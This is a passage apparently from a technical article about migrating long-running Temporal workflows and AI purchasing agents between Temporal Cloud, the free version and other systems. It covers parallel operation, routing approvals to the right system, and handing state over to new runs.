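Brex could do this in about an hour, because its agents finish that quickly. A manufacturer whose agents wait two days for approval and three weeks for delivery would have to run both systems for at least 23 days. If it started 1,000 such agents a day, about 23,000 would be in progress when it switched. The manufacturer's software would also have to track which system each agent was on, or a manager's approval could go to the wrong one.

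Even switching between Temporal Cloud and the free version takes more than changing the connection string if Workflows are running, because their histories are still in the old Service. Fateev says Temporal can move running Workflows from the free version to Temporal Cloud without downtime. A customer leaving Temporal Cloud should check whether the reverse is also possible.

Waiting for the old runs to finish may be impractical for Workflows that last a year or more. The developer can have each run stop at a convenient point and pass its essential data to a new run on the other system, much as Continue-As-New does within Temporal. A subscription might need to pass on only the customer's plan and next payment date. An agent partway through a purchase would have to pass on its conversation, approvals and the orders it had already placed, or the new run might place them again.
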